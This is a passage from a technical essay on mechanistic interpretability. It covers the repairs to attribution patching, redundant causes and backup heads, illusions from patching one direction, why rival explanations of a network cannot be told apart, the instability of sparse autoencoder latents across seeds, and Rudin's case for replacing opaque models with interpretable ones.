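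The benefit of using integrated gradients varied with the task. To test a circuit, Hanna and colleagues replaced everything outside it and measured how much of GPT-2 small's performance remained. In a task that requires matching verbs to subjects, circuits from plain attribution patching recovered none of the performance until they contained 1,000 connections, largely because the method scored an essential connection near the input too low. Circuits from integrated gradients avoided this problem. In the indirect-object task, however, both methods levelled off at about 60% of the model's performance, while circuits from activation patching quickly passed 80%.

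The third repair also comes from explainable AI. *RelP* (Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues, 2025) replaced the gradient with layer-wise relevance propagation, which passes a score for the output back through the network using a separate rule for each kind of layer. For instance, the rules hold constant the attention weights and the number by which a normalisation layer divides its input. A gradient includes the effects of tiny changes in these quantities, which can be a poor guide to the effect of a large patch.

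Rezaei Jafari and colleagues compared the scores with those from activation patching in the indirect-object task on eight models. The correlation for the MLP outputs of GPT-2 Large rose from 0.006 to 0.956. The gains for attention outputs were smaller. The method is as fast as attribution patching, but users have to choose suitable rules for each type of model. It would not help in the ReLU example, because the usual rule for a ReLU passes nothing back when its output is zero.

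Zhang and Wang's repair adds the curvature of the network's response, which they obtain from one more backward pass. For a single activation a, with δ = a′ − a, the corrected estimate is

change in y ≈ δ × ∂y/∂a + ½δ² × ∂²y/∂a²

The correction can overshoot when the patch is large. In one task on Pythia-410M, it raised the error from 22% to 47%. Dividing the patch into five smaller steps and correcting each one reduced the error to 18%. Small steps are also needed in the ReLU example, where the curvature at a = 1.5 is zero as well.

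| Repair | Origin | Measured gain |
|---|---|---|
| **Exact attention weights and layer-by-layer blocking** (Kramár and colleagues) | Study of attribution patching's own failures | Fewer important components missed; Kramár and colleagues compared rankings, not the sizes of effects |
| **Integrated gradients for circuits** (Hanna and colleagues) | Explainable AI | Circuits for naming a capital's country recover at least 20 percentage points more of the model's performance |
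| **Relevance patching** (Rezaei Jafari and colleagues) | Explainable AI | Correlation with activation patching rises from 0.006 to 0.956 for MLP outputs in GPT-2 Large |
| **Curvature correction in five steps** (Zhang and Wang) | Calculus, with integrated gradients as a rival | Error falls from 18.1% to 3.0% for indirect objects in GPT-2, against 3.3% for integrated gradients |

The best figures come from the indirect-object task, which researchers have studied more than any other. Errors in factual recall are much harder to correct. On Llama-3.1-8B, five-step correction reduced them only from 53% to 49%. Integrated gradients did no better than the correction on the smaller models where Zhang and Wang could compare the two methods. At 8 billion parameters, integrated gradients would have needed about 25 days of GPU time per task.

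Researchers in explainable AI, who had encountered the problem with gradients earlier, thus supplied two of the repairs. But three of the four studies judge success by agreement with activation patching. If activation patching gives no weight to a cause, even a perfect estimate of its results will miss that cause.

### Causes that cover for each other

In the earlier example, y = 1 − ReLU(1 − a − b), the output is also 1 when a = b = 1.5. Setting either a or b to 0 changes nothing, because the other is enough to keep y at 1, but setting both to 0 lowers y by 1. The output is overdetermined, so a researcher who patches one component at a time will conclude that neither matters. Each measurement is exact, but the researcher wrongly infers that a component plays no part because removing it alone makes no difference.

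Kramár and colleagues note that researchers can also patch in the opposite direction, starting from the reference input, where the behaviour is absent, and inserting one activation from the original input. In the example, a, b and y would all start at 0. Setting either a or b to 1.5 raises y to 1, so this reveals both causes. The original direction tests whether a component is necessary, and the reverse tests whether it is sufficient.

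Inserting a cause can also fail to reveal its effect. If the output were ReLU(a + b − 1), with a = b = 1, removing either cause would lower it from 1 to 0, but inserting either one alone into a run with a = b = 0 would leave it at 0. A researcher who doesn't know how the causes combine needs both tests, and even together they can miss more complicated combinations.

Some versions of integrated gradients detect overdetermined causes that activation patching misses. Hanna and colleagues blend the two inputs, so all the activations change together. Suppose a and b both fall from 1.5 to 0 at the same steady rate. The gradient for a is 1 only in the last third, when a + b is less than 1, so a scores −1.5 × ⅓ = −0.5. Similarly, b also scores −0.5, and the two scores add up to the joint effect of −1. Zhang and Wang instead blend one head's activation at a time and hold the rest fixed, which would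 give a and b scores of zero.

This may help to explain an odd result in Hanna and colleagues' experiments. In a task that asks for the category of a thing, such as "gems" for diamonds, one version of their method found a circuit with 2,000 connections that fully recovered the model's performance. Circuits built from activation patching scores, which their method is supposed to approximate, did not. Hanna and colleagues suspect a different reason, that the successful circuit may omit components that work against the right answer, which would improve its performance but make it a worse description of the model.

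### Backup heads and the test for completeness

Wang and colleagues found a related problem in GPT-2 small. When they disabled all three of the Name Mover Heads they had identified at once, the logit difference fell by only 5%, although they had expected the model to fail. Other heads had taken over their function, and the researchers selected the eight with the strongest direct influence on the output as Backup Name Mover Heads. They suggest that the backups result from dropout, a training technique that randomly switches off parts of a network, but they did not test this.

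In the ReLU example, both causes are active from the start, whereas a backup head has much of its effect only after someone disables the head it replaces. The Name Mover Heads do move the name in the undisturbed model, but a researcher who measured only the total effect of removing them would have thought them nearly irrelevant. Path patching found them because it changed only the direct route to the output and kept other attention heads from responding. The two results are compatible because path patching measures what a head contributes in a normal run, while removal measures how well the model performs without it.

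Redundancy also explains why a circuit can recover most of a model's performance and still be incomplete. Wang and colleagues therefore proposed a stricter test, which removes the same set of heads from the circuit and the full model and compares how each then performs. If the circuit is complete, both should lose the same amount of performance. In the ReLU example, a circuit containing only *a* recovers the full output of 1. Removing *a* from both reduces the circuit's output to 0, but the model's output stays at 1 because the model still has *b*.

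A circuit of 26 heads has about 67 million subsets, too many to test. When Wang and colleagues removed random sets of heads, or one class of heads at a time, the circuit and the model behaved alike. But they also searched for the worst sets and found gaps between the circuit and the model of up to 3.09, almost as large as the model's logit difference of 3.56. These sets mixed heads from several classes, and they could not explain them. A smaller circuit they built without the backup heads recovered about as much of the model's performance as the full circuit, so measuring recovered performance would not have revealed the omission.

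The indirect-object circuit is therefore a good answer to the charge that an explanation has nothing to do with the model. Several of its heads do what Wang and colleagues say they do, and a prediction about new sentences based on their account was correct. The circuit is a much weaker answer to the charge that an explanation is partial. Like a saliency map that highlights some real influences, it omits others, though Wang and colleagues tested for the omission and reported it.

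### Patching one direction inside a component

A component such as an attention head represents many things at once, so researchers often want to patch only part of its activation. They choose a direction and replace the activation's value along it. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) describes how this can create an illusion, in which the patch has exactly the expected effect but the model doesn't normally use that direction to produce the behaviour.

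A network with three inner units is enough to show it. For an input x, let

h₁ = x, h₂ = 0, h₃ = x, and y = h₃ + 2h₂

The output is always x, and it comes entirely from h₃. The first unit also holds x, but no later computation uses it. The second could affect the output, but it is always 0.

When x = 1, the units are (1, 0, 1), and when x = 3, they are (3, 0, 3). Suppose we patch values from the second run into the first, but only along the direction that points equally towards h₁ and h₂. The two runs differ by 2 in h₁ and by 0 in h₂, so the patch adds the average, 1, to each. The units become (2, 1, 1), and y = 1 + 2 × 1 = 3, which is the output for x = 3. Although the patch leaves h₃, the unit that matters, unchanged, the result makes it seem that we have found where the network stores the x it uses.

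The illusion arises because the direction combines a part that varies with the input but has no effect on the output, and a part that has an effect but doesn't normally vary. The patch uses variation in the first part to activate the second. No input x gives the units the values (2, 1, 1), so the patch puts the network in a state it never reaches by itself. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* reports that the same illusion can occur with sets of several directions, and demonstrates it in the indirect-object task.

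The intervention correctly showed that the patched direction can influence the output, which may be all that someone who wants to steer the model needs. But the explanation it gives of how the network computes y is unfaithful, even though the researcher obtained it by intervening. Patching h₁ and h₂ separately would expose the illusion, since neither patch changes the output. In a language model, the researcher first has to work out how to divide the direction.

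Patching a whole component avoids this problem, because the component takes on a value it had on another input. The problem matters most for methods that search for a direction with the desired effect, since the search can find such a combination. Changing the strength of a sparse autoencoder latent also moves an activation along a single direction, so a successful edit doesn't by itself show that the model uses the latent that way.

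### Choices that change the result

Researchers who intervene on a network must also choose what replaces the original activation. Wang and colleagues found that setting it to zero gave noisy results, perhaps because later parts of the network rely on the activation's usual average. They instead used its average over sentences with three unrelated names. An average over sentences from the original task would have kept everything those sentences have in common, including the repeated name. Replacing the output of a head that detects repetition with that average would have removed little of its information, so the head would have seemed unimportant.

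SHAP has the same problem, since it needs some way to represent an absent part of the input. A score from either method depends on the comparison used, so changing the comparison can change the score without any error in the calculation.

The scores also depend on how researchers measure the output. Integrated gradients scored low on the indirect-object task when Hanna and colleagues ranked connections by their effect on the logit difference. When they instead used the shift in the model's predictions for all possible next tokens, with the same model and task, the gap between integrated gradients and activation patching disappeared.

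The results also depend on the choice of prompts. Kramár and colleagues observed a few components that mattered for a single name and hardly at all for others. Averaging over many prompts makes such a component look unimportant, while a study of one prompt with that name would include it in the circuit. Both results would be correct for the prompts used. Zhang and Wang also cite a 2026 analysis in which Méloux, Peyrard and Portet found that integrated gradients gives unstable results for circuits when researchers vary the prompts or the method's settings.

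The measurements are still not arbitrary, since Wang and colleagues gave a reason for their reference sentences and another team can repeat the experiment with different ones. But if a circuit appears under only one combination of reference, measure and prompts, it is evidence only about that combination. To claim that the model performs the task through this circuit, researchers need evidence that reasonable alternatives give much the same result.

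### Attribution graphs

*Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025), by researchers at Anthropic, combines sparse latents with the search for circuits. Its attribution graphs show, for a single prompt, which latents contributed to which later latents and to the answer. The researchers compute these graphs on a replacement model rather than on the language model itself. In the replacement model, a second network made of sparse latents imitates the language model's MLPs.

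The replacement model imitates the original imperfectly, so for each prompt they add correction terms that make it reproduce the original's activations exactly. They also fix the attention weights and the scaling in the normalisation layers at their values from the original run, much as relevance patching does. One latent's direct contribution to a later latent's input is then a simple product, which a gradient computes without the estimation error of attribution patching.

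But the links are exact for the replacement model, and the original might produce the same activations in some other way. The researchers therefore test the graph on the original model by suppressing or amplifying a group of latents and checking whether later latents and the answer change as the graph predicts. The experiment that replaced Texas with another place was one such test. A successful test supports the links the researchers chose, but it is open to the same doubts as other interventions along chosen directions, particularly when the change is much larger than any that occurs in normal use.

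Fixing the attention weights also removes part of what needs explaining. When a model completes A B A B with A, an attribution graph can show that information from the third position reached the last one, but not why the head attended to the third position. It did so because the token before that position matched the current token. This matching is the essential step in the induction rule, and it happens when the model calculates the attention weights.

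The graph's other omission is a description of the correction terms. They appear as nodes, so a researcher can see how much of the answer depends on them but not what they represent. Rezaei Jafari and colleagues found that similar terms can matter a great deal in circuits made of sparse autoencoder latents in Pythia-70M. When they removed the parts of the residual stream that the autoencoders had failed to reconstruct, the model's performance on verb agreement collapsed. Removing the corresponding errors for attention and MLP layers reduced performance less.

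## Can incompatible explanations fit the same network equally well?

Statisticians call a quantity identifiable if only one value for it is consistent with the data. Knowing only that two numbers add up to 10, for example, does not identify either number. Similarly, an explanation of a network is identifiable if the available evidence rules out competing explanations. Feature attributions have well-documented identifiability problems. Circuits and sparse autoencoder latents have them too, although the best-known proof about attributions does not apply to circuits.

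### Attribution methods that disagree

Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, interviewed 25 data scientists who used methods such as LIME and SHAP at work. Of these, 22 almost always applied several methods to the same prediction, and 21 had often found that the results disagreed. By this they meant that the methods picked out different top features, ranked them differently or gave them opposite signs. Nearly all of them knew that LIME and SHAP scores are not directly comparable, so they meant more than a difference in scores. One participant had seen an explanation in which bankruptcy counted towards denying a loan and another in which it counted against denying it.

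Krishna and colleagues then applied six methods to models trained on four datasets. One of their measures, rank agreement, is the share of the top features that two methods put in the same position. For a news article classifier, rank agreement on the top 11 words was below 0.1 for most pairs of methods. This measure is strict, because one extra word near the top moves all the others down. But even ignoring order, two closely related methods, the plain gradient and the gradient multiplied by the input, shared only 61% of their top words. On photographs divided into segments, LIME and SHAP ranked the segments in nearly the same order, with a correlation of 0.90, but two gradient methods that scored individual pixels had a correlation of 0.001.

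In an online study by Krishna and colleagues, 14 participants said they met disagreements between explanation methods in their own work. Seven of them chose between methods by personal rules of thumb, such as a favourite algorithm, five had no way to choose, and two used some measure of how well an explanation fits the model. The group is small, so these proportions are rough. When participants were shown conflicting explanations, about a third of their reasons for preferring one concerned the method's theory or publication date. Another third were that the explanation matched the participant's intuition, which is a poor reason if the model may be doing something unexpected.

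Explanation methods can disagree without any of them being wrong, because they can measure different things. If a model's output has levelled off as a feature increases, the gradient for that feature is zero, but SHAP can still give it a high score because the output would be lower without it. Practitioners go wrong when they treat both as measures of how important the feature is.

### Different models with the same scores

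Choosing one method and keeping to it doesn't solve the problem either. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, proved a limit on every method that is complete and linear, which includes SHAP and integrated gradients. A method is complete if its scores always add up to the difference between the model's output and its average output on a baseline:

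φ₁ + φ₂ + … + φₘ = f(x) − E[f(X)]

Here x is the input to explain, and X is drawn from the baseline, which can be the training data or a single reference input such as a black image. A method is linear if it treats separate features separately. When a model is just a sum of functions of one feature each, f₁(x₁) + … + fₘ(xₘ), the score of feature j must be what it would be if fⱼ were the whole model. For such a model, the two properties together leave only one possible score:

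φⱼ = fⱼ(xⱼ) − E[fⱼ(Xⱼ)]

This score depends on how the model behaves at the baseline, which may be far from x. Suppose that a loan model has one input, income, that the applicant's income is 1 and that the baseline is 0. Three models could all have an output of 0 at the baseline and 1 for this applicant:

- The output equals the income everywhere, so a small rise in income helps.
- The output climbs to 1.1 at an income of 0.9 and then falls by as much as income rises, so a small rise in income hurts.
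- The output climbs to 1 at an income of 0.9 and stays there, so a small rise in income makes no difference.

Income gets a score of 1 in all three. A score of zero is no more reliable. If the output is 1 at the baseline, falls to 0.9 at an income of 0.9 and equals the income from there on, the score is 1 − 1 = 0, even though the output rises with income for this applicant.

The theorem generalises this example. Suppose someone sees only the scores and has to decide whether the output rises or falls with a feature near x. Let the specificity of their rule be its lowest chance of correctly answering "rises", over all models in the class that show one particular rising pattern near x. Let its sensitivity be the lowest chance of correctly answering "falls", over all models with one particular falling pattern. Then, for any complete and linear method,

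specificity + sensitivity ≤ 1

For any rising pattern and any falling pattern, there are two models that show these patterns near x and receive identical scores. A rule that uses only the scores must output "falls" with the same probability p for both. It is then right with probability 1 − p for the first model and p for the second, so its worst-case probabilities of being right for rising and falling models can't add up to more than 1. Tossing a coin already achieves this total, with ½ for each. The same argument works for any other pair of local patterns, such as a flat one and a sloping one.

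Bilodeau and colleagues make two assumptions. The first is that the feature can vary around its value in x and the baseline sometimes takes values outside the range in question. The second is that the class of models is rich enough to combine any local pattern of interest with straight-line pieces elsewhere. Neural networks with ReLU units usually meet the second assumption because they are made of straight-line pieces.

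The theorem does not cover linear models, where most attribution methods recover the behaviour correctly, or the plain gradient, which is not complete and reliably shows the effect of a small enough change. It also does not limit someone who can run the model repeatedly on altered inputs. Bilodeau and colleagues calculate that about 20,000 runs would be enough to detect, with over 90% probability, whether a fairly smooth model responds to a watermark of ten pixels.

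The theorem also describes the worst case, and the methods might work better on the networks that training produces. To check, Bilodeau and colleagues tested ten networks on each of eight datasets. SHAP and integrated gradients performed close to chance in almost all the experiments. Gradients and LIME sometimes did much better on tabular data, but no method clearly beat chance on images. Researchers also make the mistake in practice. In a study of clinical trials, they took SHAP-style scores near zero to mean that an eligibility rule had no effect on the trial's result.

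### Why the theorem does not cover circuits

A circuit is a claim about which internal parts carry out a task. It does not divide a change in output into scores that must add up, so the two properties don't apply to it. The theorem also concerns someone who sees only the scores, but a circuit researcher has the network and can run it on as many altered inputs as needed. Running the three loan models at an income of 1.05 would tell them apart.

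The theorem is more relevant when researchers score internal components with integrated gradients. If they take a component's score as the effect of a small change in its activation, they draw the kind of conclusion the theorem undermines. But they usually want to know what happens when they replace the activation with its value from another input. If only that activation changes, completeness helps, because it makes the score exactly equal to the difference between the two outputs.

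Bilodeau and colleagues show that models that behave differently can share one explanation. With circuits, the problem is instead that a single network can have several explanations.

### Listing every explanation of a small network

Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, trained networks small enough for an extensive search through the possible explanations. The networks learned Boolean functions, whose inputs and outputs are all 0 or 1. The main example was XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of its two inputs, p and q, is 1. One algorithm for XOR has two intermediate steps:

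E = p OR q, N = NOT (p AND q), output = E AND N

E is 1 if at least one input is 1, and N is 1 unless both are.

Méloux and colleagues tested two strategies that researchers use on larger models. In the first, "where-then-what", a researcher finds a circuit and then works out what it does. Méloux and colleagues tested the possible subnetworks one by one, removing the rest of the network each time, and kept those that still gave the right answer every time. For each of these circuits, they listed the ways to read its neurons as logic gates, on the condition that each neuron's reading followed from the readings of the neurons that feed it.

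In the second strategy, "what-then-where", a researcher starts with an algorithm and looks for it in the network. To test whether a group of neurons represents E, the researcher uses activation patching to insert the group's activations from one input into a run on another, then checks whether the output matches the algorithm's prediction. For example, the first input could be (1, 1), which gives E = 1, and the second (0, 0), which gives N = 1. Combining these values should give an output of 1, although the network normally outputs 0 for both inputs. Méloux and colleagues kept only explanations with a perfect interchange intervention accuracy, which is the share of all such swaps for which the network does what the algorithm predicts.

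Both strategies found many explanations:

| | Circuit first | Algorithm first |
|---|---|---|
| **One XOR network with two layers of 3 neurons** | 85 circuits, with 45,543 readings in total | 159 locations for just two candidate algorithms |
| **Median explanations, layers of 2 neurons** | 38 | 8 |
| **Median explanations, layers of 5 neurons** | 910,000 | 3,700 |
| **Networks with exactly one explanation** | None | Fewer than 2% |

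The medians exclude networks where the search found nothing. The circuit-first figures are lower bounds because Méloux and colleagues examined only the sparser circuits in the larger comparison.

A circuit can have so many readings partly because activations are numbers, while logic gates take only 0 or 1. A researcher has to choose which activations count as 0 and which count as 1, and several choices may work. Some combinations of values also never occur, so different gates can fit the same behavior. Suppose one neuron represents "not both inputs are 1" and another represents "both inputs are 0". The first can't be false while the second is true. If a third neuron is active exactly when the first is, it could be computing "first OR second" or copying the first, because the two differ only for the combination that never occurs. A researcher could force the network into that combination,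 but would then be studying a state that the network never reaches by itself.

Some of the competing explanations differ less than their number suggests. For one XOR network, Méloux and colleagues list all the formulas that fit, 4 out of 56 candidates. These form two pairs, and the formulas in each pair use the same neurons and differ only in whether they treat a neuron as representing a statement or its negation. Few people would consider that a different mechanism. Other differences are real. In the same network, either of two neurons could represent "at least one input is 1", and a researcher who wanted to switch off that step would need to know whether the output depends on the first neuron, the second or both.

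These networks are also very different from language models. XOR has only four possible inputs, which provide little evidence for choosing between explanations. A language model receives far more varied inputs, but it also has far more components from which to build rival explanations. The experiments don't show which matters more, though two results give some indication. The number of explanations per network fell as networks learned more functions at once, up to about four. When Méloux and colleagues trained a larger network to tell handwritten zeros from ones, they found 3,209 valid circuits in its last few layers alone. They argue that anyone who expects the problem to disappear in large models has to show why.

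The test for a circuit was also fairly easy to pass, since a circuit needed only to give the right answers. Wang and colleagues used a completeness test on GPT-2 that removes the same parts from the circuit and from the full model. This test would reject some circuits that leave out a redundant pathway, but few researchers apply it. Méloux and colleagues observe that no paper on circuits claims its explanation is the only possible one, yet many describe finding "the circuit" for a task.

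### Causal abstraction and the choice of map

The swapping test comes from the theory of causal abstraction. An algorithm is a causal abstraction of a network if its variables can be mapped to groups of activations so that setting a variable to a new value has the same effect on the output as setting the corresponding activations in the network. This is more demanding than showing that a component matters, because the algorithm's output has to match the network's after every swap.

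The definition does not specify what kind of map researchers may use. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) prove that, under assumptions they consider reasonable, any neural network can be matched to any algorithm if the choice of map is unrestricted. According to *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, the method can produce an explanation even for networks with random weights.

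An invented example shows how a map can do the work that it is supposed to find. Suppose that one layer of a network simply holds p and q, and that later layers compute XOR from them. Someone claims that this layer has already computed the answer, X. To support the claim, they describe the layer by two variables:

X = p XOR q, and q

To give X a new value, they leave q alone and change p to X XOR q. The later layers then compute (X XOR q) XOR q, which always equals X. The output matches the prediction in every swap, so the claim gets a perfect score even though the layer has computed nothing and the XOR is in the map.

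This map isn't linear, since no weighted sum of p and q equals X in all four cases. In most interpretability papers, researchers allow only linear maps, which excludes this one, so the result of Sutter and colleagues doesn't apply directly to most published work. Researchers justify the restriction by the linear representation hypothesis, the idea that networks encode features as directions in their activations.

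That hypothesis is an assumption about networks, and causal abstraction neither requires nor tests it. If a model encodes some features non-linearly, linear maps may miss them. If researchers allow more flexible maps, they have no principled way to decide how much flexibility is too much. Sutter and colleagues conclude that causal abstraction "becomes vacuous without assumptions about how models encode information". Linear maps don't remove every illusion either. The misleading patch along a single direction uses a linear map, yet it produces the expected output through a dormant pathway.

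### Autoencoders with different seeds

A sparse autoencoder starts from random weights set by a seed. If its latents are the language model's own features, the seed should make little difference. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained autoencoders that differed only in their seed. With 131,000 latents on one layer of the language model Llama 3 8B, only 30% of the latents were shared across seeds. Paulo and Belrose found the same kind of difference in several layers of three language models, with two datasets and several autoencoder designs.

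The standard design was more stable than TopK, which keeps only the strongest latents for each input. But on the artificial data of Korznikov and colleagues, TopK recovered far more of the true features than the other designs. This makes it harder to treat stability as a sign of correctness, because a method can be stable by making the same mistakes each time.

Paulo and Belrose recommend treating the latents as a "pragmatically useful decomposition" rather than a complete list of the features the model uses. The low overlap might still exaggerate the disagreement, because two autoencoders can describe the same structure in different ways. Suppose a model represents compass directions as points on a circle in a plane. One autoencoder might learn latents for north, east, south and west, and another for north-east, south-east, south-west and north-west. Either set can reconstruct any point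 on the circle exactly. No latent in one set has a cosine similarity above 0.71 with a latent in the other, so a comparison of individual latents might find no match even though both autoencoders have found the same plane.

In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) estimated the probability that each latent in an autoencoder has a similar counterpart in one trained separately. The stable latents, those likely to reappear, carried most of the information needed to reconstruct the activations and preserve the model's predictions. The unstable ones had little effect individually and mostly responded to rare surface features of the text. On artificial data with known features, separately trained autoencoders recovered the same low-dimensional spaces but divided them into different latents.

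This makes Paulo and Belrose's finding less of a problem for someone who wants an overall description of what a layer represents. It doesn't support the claim that a particular unstable latent is a unit of the model's computation, because another seed would have produced a different unit. In the compass example, "the model represents directions in this plane" would still hold with a different seed, but "the model has a feature for north" depends on which autoencoder was trained.

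### Two sources of rival explanations

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* distinguishes two reasons why several explanations can fit the same network. The first is underspecification, in which the evidence is too weak, or the range of allowed explanations too wide, to single one out. It mainly affects methods that observe or predict, such as feature attributions, probes and sparse autoencoders. The second is overdetermination, in which several pathways are each enough to produce the behaviour. It mainly affects causal methods such as ablation and circuit discovery. The XOR networks probably have both problems, since some combinations of values never occur in them and they have spare neurons that can do the same job.

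The paper expresses both problems in one framework. A researcher chooses a set of questions about the network, such as what it outputs when a given activation is set to zero. They also choose which explanations to allow, and a measure D of the error in an answer. The quality of an explanation e is then its average error:

L(e) = average over questions of D(network's answer, e's answer)

The task is identifiable if exactly one allowed explanation minimizes L, apart from differences the researcher has agreed to ignore. Identifiability therefore depends on the questions and the allowed explanations as well as the network. More data of the same kind cannot distinguish two explanations that give the same answer to every question.

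### Restricting the explanations

When incompatible explanations fit a network equally well, researchers need to restrict which explanations they consider, such as by allowing only linear maps or preferring small circuits. A restriction works if there are independent reasons to think the correct explanation satisfies it. Otherwise, it gives a unique answer only because the researcher ruled out the others in advance.

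Simplicity is often not enough to choose between explanations. If a and b can each keep an output at its full value, a circuit with only a, one with only b and one with both all reproduce the normal output. Choosing the smallest circuit rules out the one with both, which is the only complete one, and leaves the other two tied. No rule that treats a and b alike can break that tie. In the XOR experiments, too, many incompatible explanations remained among the sparsest. Méloux and colleagues ask whether an entirely different explanation should be rejected because it has one more node.

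### Asking for richer interventions

Overdetermination requires more tests. Starting with both a and b off and switching them on one at a time rules out the two incomplete circuits and leaves only the complete one.

If some allowed explanation answers every question correctly, adding questions can only reduce the number of explanations that fit. This gives researchers a reason to test a circuit with several kinds of intervention, even after it passes one. In this example, it was obvious which intervention would separate the rival explanations. In a large model, however, a redundant pathway may operate only in some contexts, and nobody knows in advance which interventions would reveal it. Méloux and colleagues also found incompatible algorithms that all had perfect scores on the swapping test, so a perfect score doesn't rule out rival explanations.

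### Accepting more than one explanation

The third reply is that an explanation doesn't need to be unique if it predicts well and helps people control the model. Méloux and colleagues compare this with the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations of classical mechanics, which describe different underlying entities but make identical predictions. Physicists use whichever is more convenient. Researchers accused of finding dormant pathways when they searched for directions in a network similarly replied that their explanations still allowed prediction and manipulation.

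The comparison holds only where the explanations make the same predictions. The circuit with only a and the circuit with only b both predict the model's normal output, so either is good enough for predicting it. But they imply different ways to stop the behaviour. Someone who trusts the first will disable a and expect the output to fall, but b will keep it where it was. This difference matters if the behaviour is dangerous, and it can't be detected from how well each circuit predicts normal outputs. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* therefore recommends reporting all the explanations that fit the evidence instead of picking one. A researcher who had observed only the normal output could report that a alone and b alone are each sufficient, and that the evidence doesn't show which the model uses.

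Researchers who claim to have found the algorithm that the network really uses cannot give this reply. Ayonrinde and Jaburi, for instance, infer from an account's success that it is probably true, but this inference is weak if incompatible accounts could pass the same tests, as they did in the XOR networks. The objection that critics raised against feature attributions therefore also applies to mechanistic explanations, though for a different reason. Attribution scores leave out much of a model's behaviour, whereas a circuit researcher can observe all of it and still be unable to tell which of several mechanisms produces it.

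## Should opaque models be replaced by interpretable ones instead of explained?

If researchers can't tell which explanation of a network is right, one response is to stop using networks that need explaining. Cynthia Rudin made the best-known case for this in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2019). She was writing about decisions in areas such as criminal justice, lending and medicine. Her argument has three premises:

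1. A post-hoc explanation cannot match the model on every input. If it did, it would be equivalent to the model, and people could use the explanation instead.
2. People cannot trust an explanation that is sometimes wrong, and so they cannot trust the model it explains either.
3. An interpretable model of similar accuracy usually exists.

Rudin concludes that when a decision can seriously harm someone, people should use the interpretable model.

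### The recidivism example

Rudin's main example is COMPAS, a commercial program that American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will offend again. It can use more than 130 factors, and the company keeps the formula secret. In 2016 journalists at ProPublica fitted a simple model to COMPAS scores. Race still mattered in that model after they accounted for age and criminal history, and they concluded that COMPAS was biased against black defendants. Rudin replied that the journalists had described their own model, not COMPAS. If COMPAS scores follow a curve with age and the simple model assumes a straight line, the simple model can attribute part of the difference to race, because race and age are correlated in the data. COMPAS might still be unfair, but the explanation could not show whether it used race.

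As an alternative, Rudin presents a list of rules that an algorithm learned from data on defendants in Broward County, Florida. It predicts whether someone will be arrested again within two years:

- If the defendant is a man aged 18 to 20, predict arrest.
- Otherwise, if the defendant is aged 21 to 23 and has two or three prior offences, predict arrest.
- Otherwise, if the defendant has more than three prior offences, predict arrest.
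- Otherwise, predict no arrest.

This list is about as accurate as COMPAS. That doesn't make it fair, since its rules explicitly penalize young men and it predicts arrests rather than crimes. But a defendant can see exactly which rule produced the prediction, and can object to that rule or correct a mistake in the record.

Rudin supports the third premise more generally with her experience of tables whose columns mean something, such as age or blood pressure. She reports that complicated models often do no better than simple ones on such data once someone has prepared the columns well. She also argues on theoretical grounds that if many different models fit a dataset about equally well, the set of good models is large and therefore likely to include a simple one. This makes it plausible that a good simple model exists for a given problem but doesn't guarantee it.

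### Does a mechanistic explanation have to be incomplete?

Mechanistic researchers also explain networks after training, and their explanations also fall short of the whole model. The circuit for indirect objects in GPT-2 small, for example, kept 87% of the model's logit difference and left out the MLPs. With sparse autoencoders, researchers can measure the shortfall directly. If ĥ is the autoencoder's reconstruction of an activation h, then

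h = ĥ + ε

where ε is the reconstruction error. The labelled latents describe only ĥ. Training keeps ε small on average, but a small error can still matter a great deal. Suppose that h = (10, 1) and that the network answers "yes" whenever the second number is above 0.5. An autoencoder that returns (10, 0) has lost 1 part in 101 of the squared length of h, or about 1%, and has changed the answer to "no". Real models show the same thing: GPT-4 and Pythia-70M both performed much worse without the part of their activations that autoencoders had failed to reconstruct.

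Researchers can add ε back, as Anthropic's attribution graphs do with their correction terms, but nobody has explained what ε represents.

So the first premise describes current mechanistic work correctly, but it proves less than it seems to. An explanation that matches a model on every input can still be useful, because it can be easier to read. For example, a network with a thousand weights might compute XOR, and the formula "exactly one input is 1" would match it on all four possible inputs. Likewise, someone who reverse-engineers a program succeeds completely if they produce source code that compiles to the same program, even though that code is in a sense the same program. Rudin could answer that people should then use the formula and discard the network. She would be right about XOR, but nobody has such a formula for a language model.

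### Can people rely on an explanation that is sometimes wrong?

Rudin describes an explanation that agrees with the model 90% of the time. It is wrong for one person in ten, and a court would not know whether it is wrong for the defendant. A circuit that recovers 87% of a model's performance would be no better for explaining a decision about a particular defendant.

An unreliable explanation can still be useful if its user can check it. *Interpretability Needs a New Paradigm* (Madsen, Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2024) suggests that models designed to be interpretable may suit critical applications, while post-hoc explanations may suit work such as drug discovery. An explanation that points to part of a genome gives scientists a hypothesis they can test in the laboratory before anyone relies on it. A judge who has to decide by the afternoon can't run a comparable test, but mechanistic researchers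 usually can. When Wang and colleagues predicted that repeating "Mary" would cause errors, they could run the sentences and count the errors.

The premise is therefore too strong as a general rule, but it applies to mechanistic work whenever someone must act on an explanation in an untested case. This includes some of the most important safety uses, such as predicting what a model will do in a new situation.

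### Looking for an interpretable language model

The third premise is the hardest to extend to large language models, because their input is text rather than a table with a few meaningful columns, and larger models have generally kept outperforming smaller ones. Nobody has found a short set of rules, like the four for Broward County, that could replace a large language model.

Madsen and colleagues point out that in many neural networks designed to be interpretable, only one part is. Some older language models, for instance, ran text through an ordinary recurrent network and then took a weighted sum over positions. People could read the weights, but the recurrent network had already mixed information from several words into each position, so a high weight on a position did not mean that the word there was important.

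The most direct attempt to make a whole language model readable comes from OpenAI. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained small transformers on Python code. After every training step, they kept only the largest weights in each matrix and set the rest to zero, leaving about 1 weight in 1,000 in the sparsest models. Each neuron then has only a few connections, which makes it harder for the model to spread one concept over many neurons.

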